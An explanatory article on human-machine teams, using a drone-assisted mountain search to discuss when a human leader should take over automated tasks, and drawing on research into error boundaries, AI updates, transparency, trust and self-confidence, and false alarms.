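# The human as team leader in human-machine teams

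## What does it mean for a person to lead a team that includes machines?

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that work toward a common goal and depend on each other's work to reach it. In many such teams, one person assigns tasks, monitors progress and answers for the result, much as the leader of an all-human team does. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, have written a great deal about one person controlling one machine. A person supervising several machines, and often several people as well, must also decide whether to take over a machine's work by hand when it seems to be going badly, and consider what will happen to everything else in the meantime.

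In a search for a hiker missing on a mountainside, a coordinator might sit in a vehicle at the foot of the slope, with four drones in the air and a ground crew of six. Each drone flies a search pattern, photographs the ground and flags shapes that might be a person. The crew walks into the places hidden from the cameras and checks whatever the drones have flagged.

Each drone is an automated team member, meaning a machine or program that carries out part of the team's work by itself within set limits. Some automated team members are AI agents, which run on AI models, but many are much simpler. The coordinator is the team leader. When she sends a drone to search a ravine and tells it to stay above thirty metres and return before its battery runs low, she is delegating, which means handing over a task together with the goal and the limits within which the drone may act. The division of tasks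 between people and machines is called the function allocation. She can fix it before the search begins or change it during the search.

An hour into the search, one drone keeps circling the same stand of trees. The team leader can send it a hint, redraw its search area or order it home. Any act that changes what the drone is doing is an intervention, and the strongest is taking over, when she flies the drone herself. Dismissing a shape that the drone has flagged is an override, which is weaker than taking over because she rejects the drone's judgement without doing its job.

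Real operations can be much more complicated than this. In *Human-AI teams*, Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023) describe a major disaster with separate teams of police, firefighters and rescue services, an assistance system in the control centre, robots inside buildings and drones overhead. All of them have to coordinate within their own team and with the other teams.

### Manual control, supervisory control and leadership

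Under manual control, a person operates the process directly, as the coordinator does when she flies a drone with a joystick. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and steps in when needed. Usually, either the machine runs continuously while the person checks on it from time to time and adjusts its program where necessary, or the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next one.

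The move from manual to supervisory control changes the job itself, not just the effort it takes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Rieth and Hagemann (2021), in *Veränderte Kompetenzanforderungen an Mitarbeitende infolge zunehmender Automatisierung*, a study of how automation alters the skills that staff need, interviewed nine air traffic controllers in Austria and Switzerland, along with four pilots. All of them reported that the controller's work was becoming more passive, and one controller described changing from an active controller into a "monitoring controller". The basic skills of the job had stayed the same, but controllers now also had to understand the system well enough to operate it and give it the inputs it needs.

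A team leader exercises supervisory control over several members at once and must also manage the connections between them. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from organisational research, in which a team is two or more individuals who, among other things, share a goal, hold roles and depend on each other's tasks. In the mountain search, the ground crew cannot check a shape until a drone has flagged it, and a drone wastes its battery if it searches ground the crew has already walked. The leader has to notice these problems and redirect people and machines.

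The standard of success also changes. Someone flying a drone by hand does well if the drone flies well, but the leader does well if the team finds the hiker. The search can get worse even as the flying improves.

### Four stages at which a machine can do a task

A search consists of several kinds of work, and a drone may do only some of them, so it is imprecise to say that "the drone does the search". Parasuraman and colleagues divide any task into four stages, based on how a person handles information: gathering it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from low to high on a ten-point scale.

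Rieth and Hagemann used this model to compare present-day air traffic control with the older method, in which controllers wrote on a printed paper strip for each aircraft. They rated the paper system very low at all four stages. Their ratings for the modern systems varied by stage (right-hand column).

| Stage | In the mountain search | In air traffic control, from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The drone photographs the slope | Very high automation: screens bring together aircraft, routes, wind and weather |
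| Analysing it | Software picks out shapes that could be a person | Moderate: the system warns of conflicts between aircraft, and controllers still do their own analysis |
| Choosing an action | A planning program selects where to fly next | Low: a tool previews the effect of a decision, and the controller makes it |
| Carrying it out | The autopilot flies the drone there | Lowest: the controller puts the decision into effect, increasingly through digital messages |

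The stages matter to a leader because she can take back one of them and leave the others to the machine. If the drone circling the trees has a sound autopilot and a poor planning program, she can choose its next waypoint and let it fly there by itself. That takes her a few seconds, whereas flying it by hand would occupy her for the whole flight. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object that levels of automation neglect the human side and are too coarse for complicated interactions between people and machines. The four stages are still adequate for describing which part of a task has passed from one to the other.

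### The argument in five steps

The case against taking over too readily goes like this.

1. The leader's attention is limited, and every member of the team draws on it.
2. Machines adapt to people less well than people do, so more of the adapting falls to the leader.
3. A leader who does not understand what a machine is doing tends to take over its task.
4. While the leader does that task, the other members go unattended.
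5. The team as a whole can therefore do worse, even if the leader does that one task better than the machine would have done it.

Every one of these is an empirical claim, and every one can be false of a particular team on a particular day.

The controllers' experience partly supports the claim that attention is scarce. Their systems apparently produced frequent false alarms, which took up time and capacity, and they had to decide whether to check every alarm or rely on their own scanning of the traffic. But they also complained of having too little hands-on work. A leader with spare capacity can take over a task with almost no downside for anyone, at least until something else happens. The claim therefore holds for busy teams and busy periods, and how often a given team is busy has to be measured.

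Machines do seem to adapt to their teammates less well than human colleagues do. A crew member who sees the coordinator struggling with the radio will hold back a routine report without being told. Hagemann and colleagues list what a machine would need to do the same, including a current model of its teammates' tasks and needs and the ability to coordinate without explicit instruction. They concede that developers cannot simply program such models in advance, partly because researchers are still investigating how people form them. The controllers' experience also suggests that machines adapt less, since the controllers had to learn the system's logic and keep it supplied with inputs.

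This is also the step that technical progress could most easily overturn. Lyons and colleagues describe adaptive automation, which changes its behaviour when sensors detect, for example, physiological signs of high workload in the operator, but such a system responds only in ways its designer specified beforehand. Hagemann and colleagues raise the possibility that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could extend to interactive behaviour in general. Even where a machine adapts badly, the leader need not do all the adapting during the job, because designers and trainers can do some of it in advance.

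The third claim is that one cause of takeovers is a lack of system knowledge, meaning the leader's understanding of how an automated team member works, what it can do and where it fails. This is the most important of the claims and has the most rival explanations. Ignorance can also have the opposite effect. Rieth and Hagemann summarise earlier research in which people trusted highly reliable automation too much and monitored it less, so they were slow to notice when it failed. A leader with this much trust in the drone would leave it circling. Leaders may also take over for reasons unrelated to ignorance. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people felt that they contributed too little when the automation was far more capable than they were, and it suggests that they may therefore intervene more often than the work requires. Teaching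 such people how the machine works would not necessarily stop them from intervening too often.

The controllers are an awkward case for this argument. They keep analysing the traffic themselves alongside a machine that also analyses it, and some said they could not always make sense of the system's messages, which fits the argument. But they duplicate the machine's work because they know its limits. They are trained to do this, since the warning tools are for information only and are sometimes wrong.

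Whether the other team members go unattended depends on how long they can work without attention and whether anyone else can provide it. A drone halfway through a long search pattern may need nothing for ten minutes, and a deputy can answer the ground crew's radio. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of automated team members one person can direct at once. This number is a rough limit, and a leader whose team is well below it can turn away from the team for a while.

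The last step is to weigh what the search gains from a takeover against what it loses. Suppose the coordinator flies the circling drone by hand for ten minutes and covers the ravine much better than its own program would have. Meanwhile, a second drone finishes its area and hovers, waiting for a new one, and the ground crew, with nobody to redirect it, climbs a slope that a third drone has already photographed. The takeover was a mistake if the ground that the second drone and the crew could have covered was worth more to the search than the ground gained in the ravine. If the hiker's phone last connected from the ravine, the takeover was probably justified. It was also justified if the drone had been drifting toward a rescue helicopter, whatever the others were doing.

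The argument also becomes weaker with each step it depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that a puzzled leader takes over in four cases out of five, that others are left waiting in four out of five of those takeovers, and that the waiting does more harm than the takeover does good in four out of five of those. Then puzzlement makes the team worse off by this route in about half of all cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). That would be a serious concern in a rescue service, but it is far from enough to support a rule that leaders should not take over.

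### Is "team leader" the right description?

So far "team leader" has been a convenient label for the coordinator. Many researchers would dispute it because they think it ranks the machine either too low or too high. The dispute is harder to settle because the field has no consistent definition or terminology, as Berretta and colleagues found when they reviewed the literature on teams of people and AI systems.

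In *Automation as an equal team player for humans?*, Rieth and Hagemann (2021) interviewed 28 experts from different industries who work with autonomous systems. They used guideline-based interviews, which follow a prepared set of topics, and compared the answers with the scientific literature. They wanted to find out whether the topics researchers discuss matter in practice, and what successful teamwork between people and autonomous systems requires. The interviews record practitioners' opinions, so they cannot show which arrangement performs better. "Equal" in the title can refer to contribution or to responsibility. Someone can believe that a machine contributes as an equal and still hold that a person must answer for what the team does, and that responsibility is a large part of what "leader" means here.

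Supporters of a non-hierarchical partnership, such as Hagemann and colleagues, want decision-making authority to shift between people and machines as the situation changes. *AI is Here to Stay*, a paper that works through scenarios of leadership alongside AI, allows an AI system to lead temporarily when the work calls for data analysis, pattern recognition or the coordination of complex information. In the mountain search, this might mean that when the thermal cameras pick up a warm spot at dusk, the planning program sends the nearest searchers there without waiting for the coordinator to finish a radio call, saving minutes that could matter. Another argument for partnership is motivational. Berretta and colleagues point to evidence that employees accept an AI system more readily, and feel better about working with it, when they see it as a teammate.

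Hagemann and colleagues, who advocate flexible authority, also raise a practical objection to it. They argue that in a system of many teams, having every member communicate with every other is impractical and chaotic, and more so if all of them may act as they like. They regard an organised hierarchy as imperative. The two positions are compatible if hierarchy is the normal arrangement and shifts of authority are exceptions agreed in advance, though this arrangement already gives up most of what the word "leader" implies.

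There is a little experimental evidence on how a machine teammate's rank affects people's trust in it. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people play a simple air traffic game. Each player guided several aircraft at once past a danger zone while an artificial teammate recommended routes, which the player could accept, reject, ignore or bypass by steering by hand. Every player held the rank of two stars. The teammate had one, two or three stars, and its advice was equally error-prone at every rank. When the teammate's rank was lower, players trusted it more and took more of the blame for failures themselves. Gall and Stanton had expected players to follow human-like agents of high rank more than those of low rank, as soldiers might.

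This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing such a team, since people seem comfortable with machines as subordinates and willing to take responsibility for the outcome. But the evidence is thin, because the rounds lasted at most 40 seconds, a badge on a cartoon figure indicated rank, and the teammate gave advice without doing any of the work.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes the opposite complaint. He argues that machines are tools and that designers should stop calling them teammates. He objects to the familiar scales of automation, which run from full human control to full automation and so imply that more of one means less of the other. He thinks a good design can have a lot of both, much as a modern camera sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer keeps full command of the picture. He also argues that designers who set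 out to build a teammate will tend to imitate people instead of using what computers do far better than people, and will blur who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Defenders of the team vocabulary have answers to some of these objections. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* holds that treating AI as a prospective teammate does not imply human-like agency, and makes it more necessary to settle who has authority and who is responsible. Lyons and colleagues add that a pilot will readily trust his life to an autopilot but would recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his human wingman, though both machines make decisions on which his safety depends. He can check the autopilot's rigid behavior, but he has to believe that the drone will help him when he needs it, and for this, they argue, people draw on the social habits they use with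 each other.

Shneiderman has the stronger argument about what machines are today. Hagemann and colleagues, who want machines to become team members, concede that terms such as "situation awareness" and "mental models" remain buzzwords when applied to machines. They say that developers can build in these features to a limited extent, producing valuable tools for well-defined settings, but that it is unknown whether such systems will ever count as team members.

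The machines don't have to be teammates for the five-step argument to apply, but several of them must compete for one person's attention, and their tasks must be linked so that neglecting one spoils another. Lyons and colleagues mention an automated warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and plans its own routes but has no apparent social relationship with the people around it. A shift manager with thirty such carts and a dozen human packers still has to decide whether to walk over and move a stuck cart by hand while the packers wait. The claim that machines adapt poorly even depends on seeing them as tools, because a machine that adapted as readily as a good colleague would leave the leader with much less adapting to do.

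"Team leader", then, describes the person's job and leaves the standing of the machines open. The dispute does matter in practice if authority passes to the machine for part of the work. If the planning program is in charge while it directs the searchers toward the warm spot, a coordinator who countermands it is overruling it rather than taking back a task she delegated. The searchers need to know beforehand whose instruction to follow.

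## What must the leader know about automated team members, and how do leaders adapt to them?

The claim that more of the adapting falls to the leader can be a description of how such teams work now, or advice that leaders ought to adapt because machines will not. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, accept the description but reject the advice, and want designers to change the machines instead. They argue that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people work around machines that communicate and cooperate badly. When one of these systems fails, people usually assume human error, though human adaptability may be what had kept it working until then.

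A coordinator at the foot of a mountain cannot wait for that. She has to work with the drones she has and know which tasks they leave to her.

### What colleagues do without being told

Members of a search team do jobs that nobody assigns and that most people would not think of as jobs. A searcher who twists an ankle radios in before turning back. When fog comes down, the ground crew suggests leaving the upper slope and following the stream.

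Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, trace this behaviour to a usually unspoken agreement that they call the Basic Compact. Participants agree to work toward the team's goals even when this sets back their own short-term aims, to repair misunderstandings, and to warn the others before dropping out. They must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. Maintaining common ground takes effort even among people. At an army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw a brigade commander call a member of his staff to check that he had noticed an event on a large shared display. The display did not show who had seen the event, so the commander had to do an aide's work.

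Their ten challenges set out what a machine would need to take part in such an agreement. The right-hand column applies each one to the mountain search.

| Challenge | What it would require of a drone |
|---|---|
| Joining the Basic Compact | Reporting that it cannot finish its area before it turns for home |
| Modelling the other members | Registering that the ground crew has fallen behind the plan |
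| Being predictable | Flying the same pattern whenever conditions are the same |
| Being directable | Accepting new limits in mid-flight |
| Revealing status and intentions | Displaying where it will fly next and why |
| Interpreting signals | Treating a long silence from the coordinator as a sign that she is busy |
| Negotiating goals | Offering a faster, rougher search when the light is going |
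| Collaborating on plans | Treating every plan as provisional |
| Managing attention | Sending one alert about a likely person instead of forty about warm rocks |
| Controlling costs | Taking up as little of the coordinator's time as the work allows |

Christoffersen and Woods had already identified two properties that designers should build in from the start, observability and directability. A machine is observable if its users can see what it is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the work. It is directable if they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to intervene. A drone coordinator needs observability to know when to intervene and directability to do so, for example to stop the drone from wasting its battery.

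Poor observability can be dangerous. Klein and colleagues describe automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to its limit, and then take over late and unprepared. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm with a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the agreement that people make with each other. Several rows of the table have become easier since then, because software can now report its plans in ordinary sentences and ask which of two goals matters more. But coordination still seems to be a weak point. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found lower trust, weaker shared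 understanding and more coordination problems in teams that included AI than in all-human teams.

Some of that gap may come from the people. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI member of each mixed team. The mixed teams still did worse overall than the all-human ones and gained less from experience, though on easy tasks there was no significant difference. Perhaps people cooperate less well with a teammate they believe is a machine, or perhaps the expert behaved differently when posing as one. If that belief is even part of the cause, better machines will not close the whole gap, and leaders will have to change something too.

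### Four parts of system knowledge

A coordinator can know a drone well in one respect and badly in another. To decide what to do about the drone that keeps circling the same trees, she needs to know:

- What it is trying to do. If its planning program aims to photograph every patch of ground, the circling may be a way of getting a view between the branches.
- What it can see. A camera that cannot penetrate the canopy will find nobody there, however long the drone circles.
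- Where it fails. The image software may mistake sun-warmed rocks for people late in the afternoon.
- What it will do next. If the drone is about to leave after one more circuit, she need not do anything.

A screen can show the drone's goal and its next move during the flight, and a manual can list what its sensors detect. Failures are harder to learn about because the manufacturer may not know them all. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that developers themselves have to test an AI system to discover what it has learned. It proposes that they give users the results as "behavior descriptions", which describe how the system performs on particular groups of cases. A note that the image software is unreliable on south-facing rock after three o'clock could save the ground crew several pointless climbs. Without such notes, the coordinator has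 to work out the pattern from experience.

### Learning where a machine fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn a machine's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In their game, online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with help from Marvin, an AI system that judged whether each object was defective. The player could accept Marvin's judgement or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Computing earned nothing, which represented the time a person loses by doing the job herself. The game assigned the correct answers at random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to inspect the objects themselves.

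With these payoffs, a player should accept only if she thinks Marvin is more than 80 percent likely to be right, since 0.8 × 4 cents equals 0.2 × 16 cents. A player who doesn't know where Marvin fails may therefore have good reason to do the work by hand. This changes how the third step of the five-step argument looks, because taking over out of ignorance can be a sensible precaution when mistakes are expensive. Telling the leader where the machine fails will help her more than criticising her for taking over.

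Players did learn, but with setbacks. For one of them, Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began working those out herself, then lost more on small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones, but made another mistake on a red one before she realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before about the 45th object. Her rule had been too narrow, so she trusted Marvin where it failed. A player whose rule is too broad, such as one who distrusts everything small, will do a lot of work by hand that Marvin would have done correctly.

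Some error boundaries were much easier to learn than others. Teams scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features (red squares, say) than when it failed on two unrelated combinations. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features. Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt performance most. When Marvin failed on only 85 percent of the problem objects and never on others, players' choices still improved over time. When it also failed on 15 percent of the other objects, their choices hardly improved, and only about half of the players chose correctly even after long practice. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a developer may do better to choose a slightly less accurate system if its errors are simpler and more consistent.

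The game probably overstates people's ability to learn. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove careless ones, but some of those removed may have been poor learners instead. Players also found out immediately whether they were right, whereas a coordinator may not discover for days that a drone flew straight over the hiker. And because the compute button never failed, players didn't need to judge their own ability. A coordinator considering taking over has to judge both her own flying and the drone's, so her self-confidence also matters. There is still little research on the subject, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error.

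### When an update undoes what the leader has learned

Experience with a machine is useful only while the machine stays the same. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on the elderly. Unaware of this, the doctor keeps trusting it with these patients.

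They tested the idea in the Marvin game. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time for the first 75 objects and 85 percent of the time for the next 75. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example, rather than on all blue squares. These players' scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. These teams did worse than teams that received no update, because the players had to relearn when Marvin failed.

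Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors. A lower score can reduce the team's earnings even when the update makes Marvin more accurate. Suppose the old Marvin gets 80 objects in 100 right and the new one gets 85, including only 72 of the original 80. The score is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. Before the update, a player who had learned the old boundary perfectly earned 80 × 4 = 320 cents per hundred objects. If she keeps following that boundary after the update, she earns (72 × 4) − (8 × 16) = 160 cents, half as much.

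The loss lasts only until the player learns the new boundary, as happened in the experiment. It is most serious when updates are frequent, or when errors are so rare that the player takes a long time to notice they now occur in different situations. A leader whose drones all receive the same update has only one boundary to relearn, but a leader with four drones from four manufacturers may have a different one to relearn every week.

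The problem also occurs outside games. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new versions were more accurate in every case, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. This increase in training data is probably a bigger change than most real updates, so ordinary updates may do less harm.

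Developers can reduce the damage during training. A program ordinarily learns by minimising L, a penalty for errors. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise L + λD, where D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily it counts. At first, raising λ improves compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the last gains in compatibility can reduce accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring updates to each user, though the gains varied widely between users. Here the developers adapt the machine for the leader, so the adaptation takes none of her attention during the search.

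### Does it help to see inside the machine?

Many designers try to spare the leader some of this slow learning by showing her what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next, which researchers call transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) examines whether transparency works by reviewing experiments published between 2000 and the beginning of 2021 that compared different degrees of it. The search found 1,714 records, of which 17 met the criteria.

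Eight of the 17 experiments used the same three-level model of transparency. In one of the eight, which involved an autonomous member of an infantry squad, the display showed the machine's current resources at the lowest level. The next level added its priorities as it followed the squad, and the highest added the predicted effect on its future resources and the uncertainty of that prediction. These levels cover most of what a leader needs to know, but none directly shows where the machine tends to fail. The uncertainty estimate comes closest, but it helps only if the estimate is high in the cases the machine gets wrong.

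Overall, the results favoured transparency. When people were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising machines, transparency seemed to improve their performance and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It did not add to their mental workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor a machine.

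The finding about workload matters most to a team leader, because a display that takes up more attention than it saves is worse than none. That finding is less certain than the summary suggests. An earlier review, which van de Merwe and colleagues discuss, found a possible sign of extra mental effort in one experiment that measured pupil size, and found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance. Results across the 17 experiments also varied with the task, the type of machine and how well designers had fitted the new information into the main display. More than half of the experiments were military. An explanation that helps a person supervise one drone could overwhelm her if four drones each give one at the same time.

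The much larger review by Kargarnovin and colleagues, which covers 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025, reaches a similar conclusion. They conclude that human-AI teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI, change how much they delegate as the task proceeds, and get cues that help them judge how much to rely on the AI without burdening them. But they did not assess the quality of the individual studies, so the agreement between the two reviews adds only modest evidence.

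### What to teach leaders

Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, start from the idea that people tend to expect machines to behave like people. They imagine someone in a self-driving car on a windy day who notices the truck alongside wavering. He would change lanes, but the car stays in the middle of its lane. He assumes the car has failed to detect the danger and overrides it, possibly steering toward another obstacle that the car had taken into account. The example illustrates the third step of the argument, but it is invented and does not show that drivers do this often.

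Dubrow and Orvis draw their remedy from research on multicultural teams. They recommend training in perspective taking, which means deliberately working out how a situation looks from someone else's position. The coordinator would then ask what the drone's camera can pick up from where it is, rather than what a sensible person would be doing there.

Dubrow and Orvis would also select people for traits that training cannot easily change. One is tolerance of ambiguity, because an AI system's behaviour may change from day to day or even hour to hour as it learns. This fits the update experiments well. Their case for selecting agreeable people is weaker. They suggest that such people may be willing to accept an AI system's decisions without fully understanding them, but players in the Marvin game lost 16 cents at a time by doing this.

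The skills a leader needs also depend on how much she delegates. According to *AI is Here to Stay*, someone who delegates routine work to an AI agent needs to understand the organisation and write clear instructions. Someone who leads AI systems as team members must also define goals clearly and know the abilities and limits of human and artificial subordinates well enough to decide who gets which task. She may have to address the machines less emotionally and more precisely than she addresses people.

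Both papers are conceptual, and neither tests whether the training it proposes makes anyone a better leader. The Marvin experiments suggest more specific training that would be easy to try, in which a trainee works through a few hundred cases chosen to include the machine's typical failures and finds out after each one whether she was right to trust it. She would then do a shorter session after every major update.

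### Should the machine adapt instead?

Klein and colleagues say that machines must conform to the needs of their operators rather than require operators to adapt to them. Johnson and Vera (2019) add that the need for collaborative skills grows as a machine becomes more intelligent. The need grows because a more capable machine usually does more of the work, and other team members depend on it at more points.

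This view now appears in the documents that engineers work from. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six broad categories. In one category, the person and the robot monitor each other's performance. The paper's example is a system that detects an operator's fatigue and adjusts operations accordingly. Another category reserves the power of override for people. The people who write specifications therefore no longer leave all the adapting to the operator, although a written requirement is not evidence that any robot meets it.

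Some researchers want both the person and the machine to adapt. Horiguchi (2005), in *Design of Co-Adaptive Interface System for Supporting Joint Task*, studied a mobile robot that a person and an automatic obstacle-avoidance program steered together. The program has no access to the person's reasons for steering one way or the other, so Horiguchi had it take small exploratory actions to learn about the person's judgement, and then adapt accordingly. He tested the method in a simulation with one person and one robot.

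Klein and colleagues themselves raise the best objection to adaptive machines, which is that making a machine more adaptable may also make it less predictable. People might then be reluctant to adjust to it because they cannot tell how it will behave. The update experiments lend this some support, since a machine that keeps changing how it works can keep moving its error boundary. In a larger team, a drone that has adapted to one coordinator's habits may confuse the ground crew or the coordinator on the next shift.

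This objection applies much more to some kinds of adaptation than to others. If a drone holds back routine messages while the coordinator is on the radio, it makes her work easier and still fails in the same places. But if it changes its search pattern to suit her style, it may start to miss people on ground where she had learned to trust it.

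## Why do people take tasks back from automation?

Poor knowledge of the system is only one of several reasons people take tasks back from automation. Researchers have mostly studied these reasons with one person and one machine. Many of their experiments also measure whether people switch automation on, which is not quite the same as taking a task back midway.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

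The best-known explanation comes from four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. Lee (1992) describes them in a doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee compared these ratings with what they chose to run by hand, including when faults occurred.

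The choices followed the difference between the two ratings:

D = T − S

Operators tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in the automation was higher than their self-confidence, measured on the same scale, and to work by hand when it was lower.

In an invented example, the coordinator on the mountain rates her trust in a drone at 7 out of 10 and her confidence in her own flying at 5, so D is 2 and she leaves the drone alone. The drone then flies past an orange jacket. Her trust drops to 4, D becomes −1, and she takes over. Lee found that a fault continued to affect trust for several trials, and Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, add that trust often stays low after a period of poor performance even when the automation is working well again. If her trust recovers by half a point with each faultless flight, D returns to zero after two flights. It may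 take longer, because while she flies the drone by hand she cannot see how well it would have flown itself.

Real operators did not switch this neatly. Lee fitted a statistical model that followed trust and self-confidence from trial to trial and included a personal bias for each operator. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers, and it still worked when he changed the faults. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but some of that fit comes from the biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so two leaders with identical ratings of trust and self-confidence could still act differently.

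Lee and Moray (1992) report in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that the operators also took control more readily than they gave it back. They switched to manual when faults disabled the automatic control, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances disrupted their manual control, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Effort doesn't explain the difference, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. This may matter more to a team leader than the rule itself, since a takeover she meant to last a minute could continue long after the reason for it has gone.

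### How well the rule has held up

Later experiments support the rule to very different degrees. Lee and Seppelt cite one in which the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people relied on a route-planning aid. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the rule with 155 students who ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up while also matching package codes. They could switch on an alert for full trucks, which was right in 13 cases out of 15. The students who refused the alert both times they had the choice were those whose self-confidence most exceeded their trust.

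In Patton's second experiment, 50 people tried to work out which ship on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own. The link between D and the use of an automated aid was weaker here, with a correlation of 0.27 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The aid raised correct answers from 26 to 43 percent, but people who did badly without it were no more likely to turn it on than people who did well. Self-confidence may therefore drive the choice while being a poor guide to whether the person or the aid should do the task.

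*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) contradicts half of the rule. In the study, 80 students picked out faulty products with help from an aid that was either more or less accurate than they were. Students who trusted their aid more relied on it more, but their self-confidence made no difference. They relied too little on the better aid, which is consistent with the rule, but they also followed the worse one when the rule predicted that they would work alone.

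Trust by itself predicts even less. Patton reviewed studies of automation that is always present and found an average correlation of only 0.13 between how much people said they trusted it and how much they depended on it. One early pasteurisation study had found a correlation of 0.71. FORRT's replication atlas entry for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* lists one attempt to repeat that early work, in 2021, and classes it as failed. The attempt differed from the original mainly on what people's trust was based on, so it is weaker evidence against a link between trust and use than "failed" suggests.

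The comparison of trust with self-confidence is still the best single explanation of these choices, but it leaves many of them unexplained. Distrust can also take up a leader's attention before she takes over a task. Lee's operators checked controllers more often when they distrusted them, and Patton's review found a moderate tendency in the same direction. A leader who checks one drone more often has less attention for the other three.

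### False alarms

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation* introduced the field's terms for choosing wrongly whether to rely on automation. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly. A coordinator disuses a capable drone if she flies it by hand, and misuses it if she lets it search a dense wood that its camera cannot see into. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their benefit.

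According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often result from how designers set the alarms. A lower threshold misses fewer events but produces more false alarms. Designers usually set it very low because missing a fire or a hiker is much worse than making an unnecessary check, but they tend to overlook the base rate, which is how rare the event is.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the drones take 5,000 photographs and the hiker appears in two of them. The image software flags 95 percent of the photographs that contain a person and 2 percent of those that don't. On average, it will produce about 1.9 correct flags and 100 false ones (0.02 × 4,998), so only about one flag in 54 is correct.

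After thirty false alarms from warm rocks, most people would respond more slowly or stop responding, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the cry wolf phenomenon. Patton notes that missed events make people less willing to trust a machine when it raises no alarm, so a coordinator who learns that the software overlooked someone may start going through the unflagged photographs herself. She has then taken over the analysis, whereas a coordinator who is tired of false alarms may just ignore the flags.

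Neither reaction is necessarily foolish. Sending the ground crew to all 102 flagged places could take days. But switching the software off would still be disuse, because the hiker is very probably in one of the 102 flagged photographs, and looking through those is far quicker than looking through all 5,000. She should keep using the software, but look at each flagged photograph before deciding whether to send the crew.

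### Seeing a machine make a mistake

People also give up on machines that make fewer mistakes than they do. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey defined algorithm aversion in 2015 as forecasters often choosing a human over a statistical algorithm, although such algorithms predict more accurately. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes their experiments, which used forecasting tasks with incentives for accuracy. People who had seen the algorithm make errors had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over an inferior human forecaster. This happened in two areas of judgement, and in one of them the human forecasters produced nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

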